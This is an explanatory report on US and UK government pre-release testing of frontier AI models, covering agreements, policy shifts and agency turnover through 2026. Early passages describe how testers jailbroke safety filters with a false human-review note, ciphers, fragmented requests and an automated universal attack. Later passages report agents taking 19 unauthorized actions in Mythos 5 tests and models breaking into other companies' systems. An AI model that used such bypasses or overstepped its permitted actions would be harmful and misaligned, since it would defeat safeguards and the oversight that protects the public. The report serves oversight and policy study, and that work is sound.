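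Anthropic gave both governments' testers a range of models, from ones with no safeguards to ones with full safeguards, so they could develop an attack on an easy target and then refine it against harder ones. The testers could also see the scores Anthropic's filters gave each attempt, and read internal documents on how the filters worked and their known weaknesses.

The testers found they could get past early filters by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the material, a flaw Anthropic then patched. They also disguised harmful requests with ciphers, or split them into fragments scattered through harmless text, and Anthropic improved its filters in response. More recently, the testers built a system that automatically refined attacks and turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one. Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards when it published its account.

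In May 2025, the UK institute began working with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse. The work continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with roughly weekly meetings. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy guidance. It also switched off the system that would normally have banned their accounts. The testers could read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for misuse, but it isn't clear from OpenAI's description whether they could read the hidden reasoning of ChatGPT Agent or GPT-5.

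The British testers produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI changed product settings that had let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation, fixed faults in how it enforced its policies, and trained some of its filters further. By OpenAI's account, the UK institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Universal attacks were still possible, but developing one took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried.

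The two flaws that the American testers found in ChatGPT Agent would also have let an attacker impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. The center's experts, who used ChatGPT Agent itself to help with the search, at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers. They learned that the flaws were exploitable only after further analysis, and a short testing window might well have ended before then.

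Both governments confirmed the collaboration, so it is well established. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) attributes concrete security improvements to the center's work with the UK institute. For details, both NIST and the AI Security Institute refer readers to the companies' posts, so the evidence for specific findings and repairs is mainly what the companies chose to describe.

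Anthropic attributes the findings in its account to the government testers as a group, so a reader judging American access can't tell how much the Americans contributed. OpenAI separated the two bodies' work more clearly.

OpenAI described the British work as a continuing collaboration not tied to a single launch. A record organized by release can miss such ongoing access, because testers may work with a company for months without a system card listing a separate test.

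### The record by release

"Before release" became harder to define in 2026, when Anthropic restricted its Mythos 5 and 5.1 models to selected American organizations. A government could receive one of these models after its official launch and still be among the first to test it. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the UK institute was allowed to test Mythos 5 despite the restriction but did not receive Mythos 5.1 before release.

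The British institute's tests of Mythos 5 were unusually open. It turned off Anthropic's cyber safeguards and deliberately gave the agents internet access. It recorded 19 unauthorized actions across 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. Anthropic then tightened its containment and monitoring and paused some outside cyber evaluations. Testing can therefore lead a company to restrict later testing, at least for a while.

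Model names can also be misleading. Claude Fable 5.1, which is generally available, has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 but more restrictions on what it will do, so someone checking access to either should look up both.

The table sets out what public sources establish about individual releases. "Not named" means only that the source does not mention the body.

| Release | US center | UK institute | Evidence |
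|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (October 2024) | Tested before release | Tested before release | Joint report; Anthropic's addendum |
| OpenAI o1 (December 2024) | Tested an early version before release | Tested an early version before release | Joint report; OpenAI's card |
| OpenAI o3-mini (January 2025) | Not named | Not named | OpenAI's card |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Tested before release | Tested before release | Anthropic's card |
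| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | Early access for cyber and biological tests | Early access for wider tests, including safeguards | OpenAI's card |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (May and August 2025) | Tested safeguards before release | Tested safeguards before release | Anthropic's account; general confirmation from both governments |
| ChatGPT Agent (July 2025) | Early access; red teaming after release | Tested biological safeguards from May | OpenAI's account; general confirmation from both governments |
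| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Not named for this model | Tested biological safeguards from May | OpenAI's account; general confirmation from the UK institute |
| Claude Mythos (April 2026) | Not named | Had access; published findings six days after the announcement | The New York Times |
| Claude Mythos 5 (2026) | Government review; body not named | Tested; timing unclear | Ticong |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | Not named | No access before release | Ticong, citing the Financial Times |

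The table leaves out GPT-6, GPT-6.2 Astra, the Claude Fable models, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Gemini 4. Their absence doesn't indicate whether governments tested them. Judging access in the last months of 2026 requires answering the same questions from those models' system cards.

Even so, the 2025 rows are fairly good evidence that American access continued after the change of president and the center's first change of name. The o3 card covers the new presidency, and the ChatGPT Agent account covers the summer after the renaming. The evidence for British access is stronger still in 2025, but it weakens in September 2026, when Mythos 5.1 was released to its first users without a British test.

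Google DeepMind is harder to place in such a table. Isaac and Larter stated that the company had worked with the UK institute on its "most capable models" since November 2023, but they didn't list the models. Their statement therefore can't establish whether the institute tested any particular model before release. Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 became the subject of a dispute.

There is less public evidence for xAI and Microsoft. NIST's May 2026 announcement shows that each has an agreement, which answers the first of the five questions. Answering the other four would require a system card or an official report on a particular model.

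### What a total of more than 40 evaluations shows

The center's most quotable evidence that its work continued is NIST's May 2026 figure of "more than 40 such evaluations." The total includes unreleased models, which the center could not have evaluated without some access. NIST called these models "state-of-the-art" at the time, so at least some of the work was probably recent.

The rest of the figure is hard to interpret because the word "such" refers back to a sentence that covers testing before release, assessment after release and other research. A center could have used the same words whether it had tested two models before release and 38 afterwards or almost all of them before release.

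NIST did not define "evaluation" either. The joint exercise on Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered four areas, and an agency could count it as one evaluation or four. Forty evaluations might therefore mean 40 models, or 10 models tested in four areas each. The total may also include models from companies without an agreement with the center, since the center later evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K3.

Readers can't tell from NIST's total whether testing sped up, slowed down or paused after January 2025, because NIST gave no starting date and no breakdown by year. The center completed about two evaluations a month if the count began with the memoranda of August 2024, or nearly four a month if it began when the center took the name CAISI in June 2025.

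To judge whether access continued, a reader would also need to know how many major models the companies released in the same period and how many of these the center received before release. The forty evaluations could include every model from one company and none from another.

A later, higher total would show that the center had kept working, but it would leave the same uncertainty about early access. The center could remove much of that uncertainty by publishing, even months late, each model's name, the date testers first had access and the release date. This would not reveal how to defeat a safeguard, although companies might object to naming models they had decided not to release.

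## The US memoranda under a new administration, January 2025 to May 2026

When Trump took office, the memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic were less than five months old, and NIST had publicly linked them to Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump had promised to repeal. Congress had never written the testing body into law, so Trump and his commerce secretary could reshape it without a vote.

Before the inauguration, groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of others pressed lawmakers to fund the US AI Safety Institute and make it permanent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*. Not everyone close to the new administration agreed. Senator Ted Cruz, the incoming chair of the Senate's commerce committee, was a vocal critic of Biden's order. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government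 Security Reviews* (2026) noted that the center still had no permanent legal standing in May 2026.

### What the revocation did and did not do

Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, on 20 January 2025. It was one of 78 measures he canceled in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The document does not mention NIST, the institute or the memoranda. But Trump also told two of his policy directors to review all federal actions taken under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate.

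A second order, on 23 January, dealt only with AI. It required Trump's advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's AI order and identify anything that might conflict with the new policy (Federal Register, 2025). That policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Agency heads would then suspend, revise or rescind the conflicting actions where appropriate and lawful.

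It is debatable whether the memoranda fell under these reviews. NIST had tied the testing to Biden's order, but the two companies had signed voluntarily. Even if the memoranda counted as actions under the order, an official would have had to find a conflict and decide to act on it. Nobody seems to have announced such a finding. It would also have been odd, because testing whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons serves national security, one of the new policy's own aims.

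The revocation therefore removed the political basis that NIST had claimed for the memoranda and exposed them to review, but it didn't cancel them. It didn't abolish the institute either, as Meyer (2025) pointed out a month later in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*. On 4 February 2025, NIST updated the web page that had announced the memoranda and left in the sentence crediting Biden's order. The update may have been purely technical, but an agency that had just been told to drop the agreements would probably have removed the page.

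#### The national security memorandum that stayed in force

Biden had also given the testing a second basis that got less attention, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called NSM-25. This kind of memorandum is an instruction from the president to his agencies, unlike the memoranda of understanding with companies. It made the institute the government's main point of contact with private AI developers for voluntary testing before and after release. It also gave the institute 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to pursue testing of at least two frontier models before their release.

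Trump could have rescinded NSM-25 on his first day too. The Institute for Law & AI noted before the inauguration that national security policy tends to show a good deal of continuity between administrations. Trump ordered a review of all Biden's national security memoranda, with recommendations due in 45 days, but he did not rescind and replace NSM-25 until June 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A presidential instruction to test frontier models before release therefore remained formally in force from Trump's inauguration through the new agreements of May 2026.

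Biden issued NSM-25 expressly to carry out a section of his AI order, so it was tied to the order much more closely than the memoranda with companies were. If revoking the order didn't end NSM-25, it is hard to see how revocation could have ended two voluntary agreements with private firms.

It is less clear whether NSM-25 kept the testing going. The institute appears to have met the 180-day target, since it tested OpenAI's o1 in late 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 before their releases in early 2025. But staff may have been following the memoranda and their existing plans rather than NSM-25, and officials who disliked the work could have ignored an instruction from the previous administration.

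### The departures and threatened cuts of early 2025

A more immediate danger to the testing was that the people doing it would leave or lose their jobs. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left on 5 February 2025, sixteen days after the inauguration. Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) reported that she had overseen the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and that the administration's plans for the institute were unclear. Her departure was not very surprising. As an economic policy aide to Biden, she had helped write the order that Trump had just revoked, according to Whitford's *US AI Safety Institute head Kelly departs* (2025).

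NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had stepped down at the start of the year, so neither the institute nor its parent agency had a permanent head. The institute's staff were also left out of that month's international AI summit in Paris.

On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, about one in seven of its staff, and that this would leave the AI Safety Institute "gutted". The cuts targeted employees on probation, which usually lasts a year in federal agencies. Most of the institute's staff were still on probation because it was so new. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) gave a similar total and reported that some employees had received verbal notice, but that officials had not yet made a final decision on the scope.

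The dismissals that followed were much smaller. Axios (2025) reported that NIST fired 73 probationary employees on 3 March. Of these, 42 worked in the offices that handle subsidies and research for the semiconductor industry, and none were technical staff. Testing models is technical work, so this round probably did not include the people who do it.

That conclusion is limited because Axios relied on unnamed sources, and its figures cover people whom NIST fired, not those who left because they expected to be next. A testing body can lose much of its expertise through such departures, especially when AI companies pay far more. No public count shows how many testers the institute had before and after these weeks. The best evidence that it kept enough of them is that OpenAI credited the institute with early access when it released o3 six weeks after the firings.

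The new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have helped reduce the cuts, though whether he personally did so is not known. At his confirmation hearing, he had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI, and said he wanted a "light-touch model" built on standards, like the one used in cybersecurity. Meyer noted at the time that this was at odds with the reported plan to gut the institute.

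Press coverage from February 2025 is a poor guide to what happened to the testing. Meyer wrote that the institute seemed "effectively done for", which was a reasonable reading of that week's reports and implied that the agreements had lost their government partner.

### The consortium's research agreements

In March 2025 NIST also changed the wording of some research agreements that are separate from the memoranda. These were with members of the institute's consortium, a much larger group of organizations that help NIST develop guidelines and measurement methods. The change appears to reflect Trump's instruction to remove "ideological bias" from AI. That instruction had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners by April, according to *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025).

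Joining the consortium did not commit a company to hand over unreleased models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta all joined in early 2024 to help with guidelines, but only OpenAI and Anthropic then agreed to testing. Musk's xAI did not join the consortium but reached a testing agreement two years later.

The new consortium wording therefore reflects the administration's priorities for AI research, but it is not evidence that anyone altered the testing memoranda in March 2025. The administration's later plans also kept the consortium's work separate from testing. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, assigns the consortium to help develop the science of measurement and the center to test frontier models for security risks.

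### The reorganization of June 2025

On 3 June 2025 Lutnick announced that he would turn the institute into CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

The tasks listed below that quotation were more familiar. The center would "establish voluntary agreements" with companies that develop or evaluate AI, and lead unclassified tests for abilities that could threaten national security. It would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The department's statement did not mention the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, but a center told to make voluntary agreements had little reason to abandon the two it already had.

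The fullest public statement of the old mandate is the section on testing in NSM-25. The table compares it with Lutnick's list.

| Subject | NSM-25, October 2024 | Lutnick's statement, June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with companies | Government's main contact for private AI developers | Industry's main contact in government | Kept |
| Agreements | Voluntary testing, with no instruction to sign agreements | Establish voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Added |
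| Timing of tests | Before and after release | Not stated | Dropped |
| Secrecy | Lead unclassified tests; other agencies run classified ones | Lead unclassified evaluations; coordinate with defense and intelligence agencies | Mostly kept |
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Named | Named | Kept |
| Autonomous behavior | Test whether models can act maliciously on their own or automate the building of dangerous models | Not named | Dropped |
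| Civil rights, privacy, bias and free expression | Test where appropriate | Not named | Dropped |
| Guidance for developers | Risks to safety, security and trustworthiness, including harassment and impersonation | Measuring and improving security; voluntary standards | Narrowed |
| Reports to the president | At least one a year, summarizing test findings | None listed | Dropped |
| Foreign AI | No task in the section on testing | Assess rivals' systems, their spread and any hidden "backdoors" | Added |
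| Foreign regulation | No task in the section on testing | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" rules abroad | Added |

The most important omission for access was timing. Biden had explicitly asked for "pre-deployment" testing, while Lutnick referred only to testing and evaluations, which the center could have done after models went on sale. The center still got early access that summer, to ChatGPT Agent among others. But from June 2025 that access depended on the memoranda and the companies' goodwill, without explicit support in the secretary's instructions.

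Dropping autonomous behavior from the list may have mattered less than it seems. Lutnick introduced his three examples with "such as", so the center could still test for other dangers. American testing may also have narrowed before he spoke, since OpenAI's system card for o3 lists autonomy among the British tests but not the American ones. But one system card is weak evidence of a trend, and the two governments may simply have divided the work.

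NSM-25 was still in force, so for the next year the center had two sets of instructions, the older of which came from the president's office. The center was still formally required to report to the president each year, with the first report due in July 2025. It is unclear whether it ever sent one. Because Lutnick had acted under Trump's direction, officials presumably followed the newer instructions wherever the two sets conflicted.

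MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group that supported the institute, thought its core mission was continuing after the reorganization and credited support from both parties and from industry. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece, argued that the new name marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation, speed and global competitiveness. Carvao seems right about the mandate as a whole, because many items on the old list disappeared, but MacKenzie's view fits the testing agreements better. The three risks that had occupied most of the American testers' time remained on the list, which also put more emphasis on signing agreements than the old one had.

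### What the AI Action Plan added

The order of 23 January had also called for an AI action plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has a section on keeping the government at the forefront of evaluating national security risks in frontier models. It recommends that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier systems "in partnership with frontier AI developers" and with agencies that have expertise in cyber risks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

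The plan gives a reason for this that Lutnick's statement lacked. It argues that because America leads in AI, the dangers in its best models are probably ones that foreign adversaries' models will soon pose. Testing American models then becomes a way to prepare for other countries' models, which is much easier to defend in an administration that opposes regulating American companies. The plan's criticism of Biden's order is consistent with this, since it objects that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" and not that the government had been testing models.

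The plan also asks for regular updates to the government's tests and for agencies, including CAISI, to recruit leading AI researchers. The call for recruitment was a sharp turn from the dismissals threatened five months earlier. The plan also revives some of the concern about autonomous AI by proposing a research program on interpretability, robustness and AI control, with CAISI as a partner. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a January 2026 hearing, explains "AI control" as ensuring that AI systems remain under human control.

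However, the plan is a fairly weak basis for the memoranda. Its actions are recommendations, and those on testing have no deadline or budget. The recommendation on frontier models doesn't mention the existing agreements and, like Lutnick's list, doesn't specify whether testing should come before release. The plan's value was political, because a company that continued to share models could now point to a Trump policy, and officials at the center could defend their work without referring to Biden.

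In September 2025 NIST presented the center's work with OpenAI and Anthropic as something Trump had asked for through the plan. In the same announcement it wrote that CAISI had "assisted American AI developers in this area for the last year". CAISI had existed under that name for less than four months, so NIST was counting the old institute's work, back to roughly the time of the memoranda. NIST treated the work of both bodies as one continuous program but gave a new reason for it.

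### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which raised the number of companies from two to five. Meta, a member of the consortium since 2024, was not one of the five, although SecureWorld wrote that every major American frontier lab now took part. The announcement restored the explicit promise of testing before release, which was missing from both of the previous year's policy documents.

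Axios called the expansion a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails. That fairly describes the administration's broader policy, but it is a bit misleading about testing, because the action plan had recommended partnerships of this kind more than nine months earlier. Axios probably had a larger reversal in mind. The day before, The New York Times had reported that the administration was considering a mandatory review of new models, prompted by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. That possibility may have made a voluntary agreement more attractive to companies, although they had probably been negotiating for some time already.

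#### When the older agreements changed

The same announcement was the first public news that the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements had changed. NIST attributed the renegotiation to the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, but gave no date for it.

Because the renegotiated agreements reflect the action plan, they were most likely finished after it came out on 23 July 2025. NIST described the renegotiation as complete on 5 May 2026, a little over nine months later. Negotiators could have started before the plan came out, perhaps soon after the June reorganization, and officials may have seen drafts of the plan before its release.

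Press reports don't narrow the date of the renegotiation much further. SecureWorld called the agreements "recently renegotiated", which suggests the spring of 2026, while MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, wrote only that the center had renegotiated them since 2024. Neither named a source with direct knowledge of the date, and "recently" may be just a journalist's paraphrase of NIST's announcement. NIST's September 2025 statement contains nothing about new terms. This is weak evidence for a later date, since an agency eager to credit the action plan would have had a good opportunity to mention them there.

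#### What probably changed

NIST's stated reason for the changes is the best clue to what they were, since neither version of the texts is available. If the purpose was to match the secretary's directives and the action plan, the most likely revisions are the points on which those documents differ from the 2024 approach: the center's new name, a stated purpose of national security instead of AI safety, and perhaps a shorter list of risks. Support for classified testing may also have been new, as NIST had not mentioned it in 2024.

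Neither the directives nor the plan covers how long testers should have access to a model or what they may publish, so they gave the negotiators no particular reason to change those terms. Either side may still have asked for changes, such as tighter confidentiality for the companies, but no public evidence shows whether either did.

### Survival or replacement

This history can be read to mean either that the August 2024 memoranda survived the change of president and officials later updated them, or that the Trump administration dropped Biden's agreements and made its own with the same companies.

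Official statements suggest that the earlier memoranda survived. A spokesperson told Axios that the two partnerships were "ongoing" and reflected updated memoranda, and NIST described the three new agreements as building on them. However, both the spokesperson and NIST had an interest in suggesting stability, and an "updated" memorandum can be an entirely new document.

The case that the 2024 memoranda were replaced rests on how much changed around them. By May 2026 the government's testing body had a new name, a new mandate and a new stated reason for testing models. If the negotiators rewrote the purpose of the tests, the risks they covered and their setting, little of the original may be left beyond the exchange of early access for feedback. Saying that the memoranda survived would then give the 2024 drafting too much credit.

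Between 20 January and 23 July 2025, the institute lost its director, nearly lost most of its staff, and then got a new name and mandate. Its testers still got early access to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and other models. The renegotiated agreements almost certainly didn't exist yet, so the only memoranda known to have been in place were the ones signed under Biden. The original agreements therefore lasted through the most dangerous part of the transition. The renegotiated agreements, if they did replace the originals, came later and with the companies' consent.

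The agreements formally survived under either reading, but the difference could affect when they end. If officials amended the 2024 memoranda, any end date or notice period probably carried over, and a three-year agreement, for example, would expire in August 2027. If they signed new memoranda, the term would have restarted, possibly as late as spring 2026, and could extend into the next presidency, which begins in January 2029.

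## Director turnover, unpublished results and new US testing agencies in 2026

No company or official appears to have announced the end of a testing agreement since the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. But within a few months the center lost two directors, published far less and began answering informally to the White House. An executive order also put other agencies in charge of testing models for dangerous cyber abilities. Donald Trump was president and Howard Lutnick was commerce secretary throughout, so none of these changes followed from an election.

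### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run the center. He started on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic. The company was then in a bitter dispute with the administration after refusing to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions.

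Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the Commerce Department had chosen someone else while Burns was still going through onboarding. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

The two accounts differ on who made the decision, but neither mentions any fault in Burns's work. The Post's version is more convincing because it explains why anyone would drop a director in his first week. Burns would also have had a conflict of interest in testing his former employers' models, but the department did not give that as a reason.

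The dismissal doesn't seem to have affected the center's agreement with Anthropic. Less than two weeks later, a spokesperson told Axios that the partnership was ongoing. Other parts of the government were also still working with the company. Mitchell cites a report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects classified networks, was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview that month.

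Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced Burns and was in charge when the center announced the May agreements. On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed to Axios that Fall was resigning, three months after his appointment. A department official said the job was always meant to be temporary, and that NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, had spent several weeks reviewing candidates. Raman took office on 30 June, so he must have started looking for Fall's successor almost immediately.

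It is therefore plausible that Fall's exit was planned, but in April a department spokesman introduced him as the center's next director without calling the appointment temporary. The department gave CyberScoop no details about the circumstances of his departure, and NDTV reported that the administration had not disclosed a reason. In August Khanna cited public reports that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall, and asked Lutnick to justify the removals. The evidence of an ouster is considerably better for Burns than for Fall.

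Raman became acting director while still running NIST. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant on 8 November, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The job may be hard to fill. In *‘It feels like early COVID’*, a policy expert told CNN reporter Gold that the center needed someone technical and politically savvy, with a big enough name to attract the right specialists. Anyone with that background has probably worked for an AI company, and Burns's dismissal may put such people off.

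### The order to stop publishing

The White House began to limit the center's public role within days of the May announcement. According to Gold's sources, it asked the center to delete its notice about Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI because the notice would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign. Their account is the best available explanation for the missing web page. The request also suggests that the White House objected to the publicity or the center's role rather than to early access, since the order invited companies to share models before release.

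On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's account. The instruction came amid growing concern that advanced models, including Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

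The Journal reported that the center would probably continue testing models internally and working with other agencies. Gold's sources described tighter limits in late August, saying the White House had told the center to stop communicating with the public and had kept it out of interagency meetings. The restrictions may have grown over the summer, or the Journal's sources may have been too optimistic. The center was still working with the NSA, however, so it had not lost all contact with other agencies.

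The halt was partial. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, six weeks after the Journal's report. Kimi K3 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The testers had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. They also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never exploited one to run code of its own choosing, while the leading American models did so with 20 on average.

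In this assessment, the testers ran the American models with system-level safeguards disabled. Ordinary users can't do this, so the companies had presumably given the two governments special versions. But those models also had public versions, so the results don't show that the testers received anything before its release.

The choice of model may explain why the White House allowed the report. The report put a Chinese system well behind American ones, and its written findings did not name the leading American models. There was also less to keep secret, since Moonshot planned to let anyone download Kimi K3 within days. In October the company Scale published a benchmark through a partnership with the center. The Associated Press said in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research." That is therefore a little too broad, but it seems fair of the center's reports on individual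 American models.

#### Questions from Congress

Members of both parties objected. On 26 June, in *CAISI Letter*, the Republican senator Budd (2026) asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, to let the center keep working alongside other agencies and publish as much of its research as possible. He supported giving the NSA a part in the work. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the center's earlier reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security weaknesses in its models.

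Khanna, a Democrat, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August and asked for answers by 1 September. He wanted to know about the directors' exits, the missing documents about the agreements, and why officials had blocked the center's reports. He also raised an omission from the center's latest evaluations of Chinese models, which reportedly no longer covered whether the models repeat Communist Party talking points. Trump's AI Action Plan had told the center to study that question and, "as appropriate", to publish the results.

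This omission may have had a diplomatic reason, or the center may have lacked the staff. Concern about helping attackers doesn't explain it very well, because a finding that a chatbot repeats propaganda is of little use to a hacker.

The letters had little visible effect. The halt in publishing was supposed to last while agencies implemented the executive order, and in early August they finished the framework the order called for. Three months later, the Associated Press still described the center as having stopped publishing.

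### Who tests what under Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its section on frontier models, as printed in the Federal Register, deals only with "advanced cyber capabilities", such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process to measure these capabilities and to design a voluntary framework with AI developers.

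A developer that takes part would go through three steps:

1. It asks the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model", which depends on how the model's cyber abilities compare with a classified threshold.
2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together select the partners that will get early access, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

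The 30-day limit was a compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that a May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14. The most intensive testing that the UK institute planned in 2024 took several weeks, which would fit within 30 days but not within 14, at least if the testers had to report before release.

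The table shows how the order divides the work and how little of it goes to NIST, the center's parent agency.

| Task | Who leads | NIST's part |
|---|---|---|
| Develop the classified cyber tests | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Its director is consulted |
| Make the "determination" about covered models | The NSA's director | None listed |
| Design the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with developers | Its director is consulted |
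| Select trusted partners | The government and the developer | None listed |
| Run a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws | Treasury | None listed |

The order's wording leaves some doubt about what the NSA's director decides. It directs the three agencies to determine the threshold for a covered model and to share assessments with developers as appropriate, then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director. Literally, that phrase refers to the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to include deciding whether a particular model qualifies, which is plausible because someone has to make that decision. Budd read it as the power to decide when to share the assessments. The framework, which the government has kept secret, may settle the question.

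On either of the first two readings, the NSA has much influence over its own test. The Federation of American Scientists argues that this leaves nobody outside the process with the right expertise to catch mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the standards. These centers work under agreements that restrict outside jobs, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. The drawback is that their assessment would add a step to a process that may last no more than 30 days.

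CISA may be too weak to balance the NSA's influence. According to the Brennan Center, the Trump administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. Treasury has more political influence, and the Journal called the order a win for its secretary, Scott Bessent, as well as for Cairncross. But testing whether an AI model can break into a network is closer to the NSA's normal work than to Treasury's.

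#### What is left for the US center

The order doesn't name the center. NIST is involved only through the commerce secretary. After the May draft, according to BGR, officials added the secretary to the list of people to consult. The three lead agencies may coordinate with others "as appropriate", so the center could still run some of the tests, but the order doesn't guarantee that it will.

The order doesn't cancel the center's agreements with the five companies either. It doesn't cover biological and chemical risks, so these remain the areas where the center's role is clearest. In cybersecurity, the center can keep testing under its own agreements, but companies now have another part of government to satisfy. A company that has just given the NSA a month with a model may not want to give the center another two weeks to test similar abilities, so the center could lose access without anyone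 breaking an agreement.

Officials disagreed about whether the new process was needed, and some told the Journal that the order gave a new group work the center was already doing. According to Gold, some favored routing all testing through the NSA, while others thought only the center had the right staff and feared that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work. Much of the industry preferred the center, which already had agreements and technical expertise. The week before the Journal's report, OpenAI had called for strengthening the center.

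An agreement with the center therefore no longer shows who is testing a company's models. In September the White House asked developers to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had finished their reviews. This implies that American agencies were doing some testing before release, but it doesn't show whether the center was involved. If another agency had taken over, the government would still have had access to the models even though the center had lost it.

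### The secret framework

A White House official announced on 3 August that the administration had finalized the tests, two days after the order's deadline. The official didn't immediately explain how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House invited Anthropic to discuss the tests the next day, and reportedly invited OpenAI and Google as well. Days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during testing.

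The companies presumably learned more at that meeting than the public did, but in late August Gold found that they were still confused about which models the government would review. In September CBS News reported that the framework remained hidden. Developers can hardly comply reliably with a voluntary scheme if they don't know which models it covers.

The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and sued to get them. It reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined in a letter to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

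There is a reasonable case for keeping the test results secret. A column in Semafor argued on 5 August that the real value of the tests was to give the government early knowledge of what new models can do. That knowledge could help it attack and defend computer networks, and publishing the results would give away some of the advantage.

The Cato Institute (2026), which favors limited government, replied in effect that outsiders could not tell whether the process was fair. It warned of abuse and cronyism, and asked whether a company that had made a false safety claim could still be liable for harm if the government had let the model through. It preferred that Congress write the rules, partly because legislation would last longer.

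Secrecy is much easier to justify for the tests than for the rules around them. An attacker learns little from knowing which companies take part, how many days the testers get or who can challenge a decision. Secrecy about how trusted partners are chosen is especially likely to invite suspicion, because early access to a powerful model is commercially valuable. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a partner after consulting the NSA and CISA. NIST would then have a defined job in the process, and the benchmarks would stay classified.

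### New names and new offices in autumn 2026

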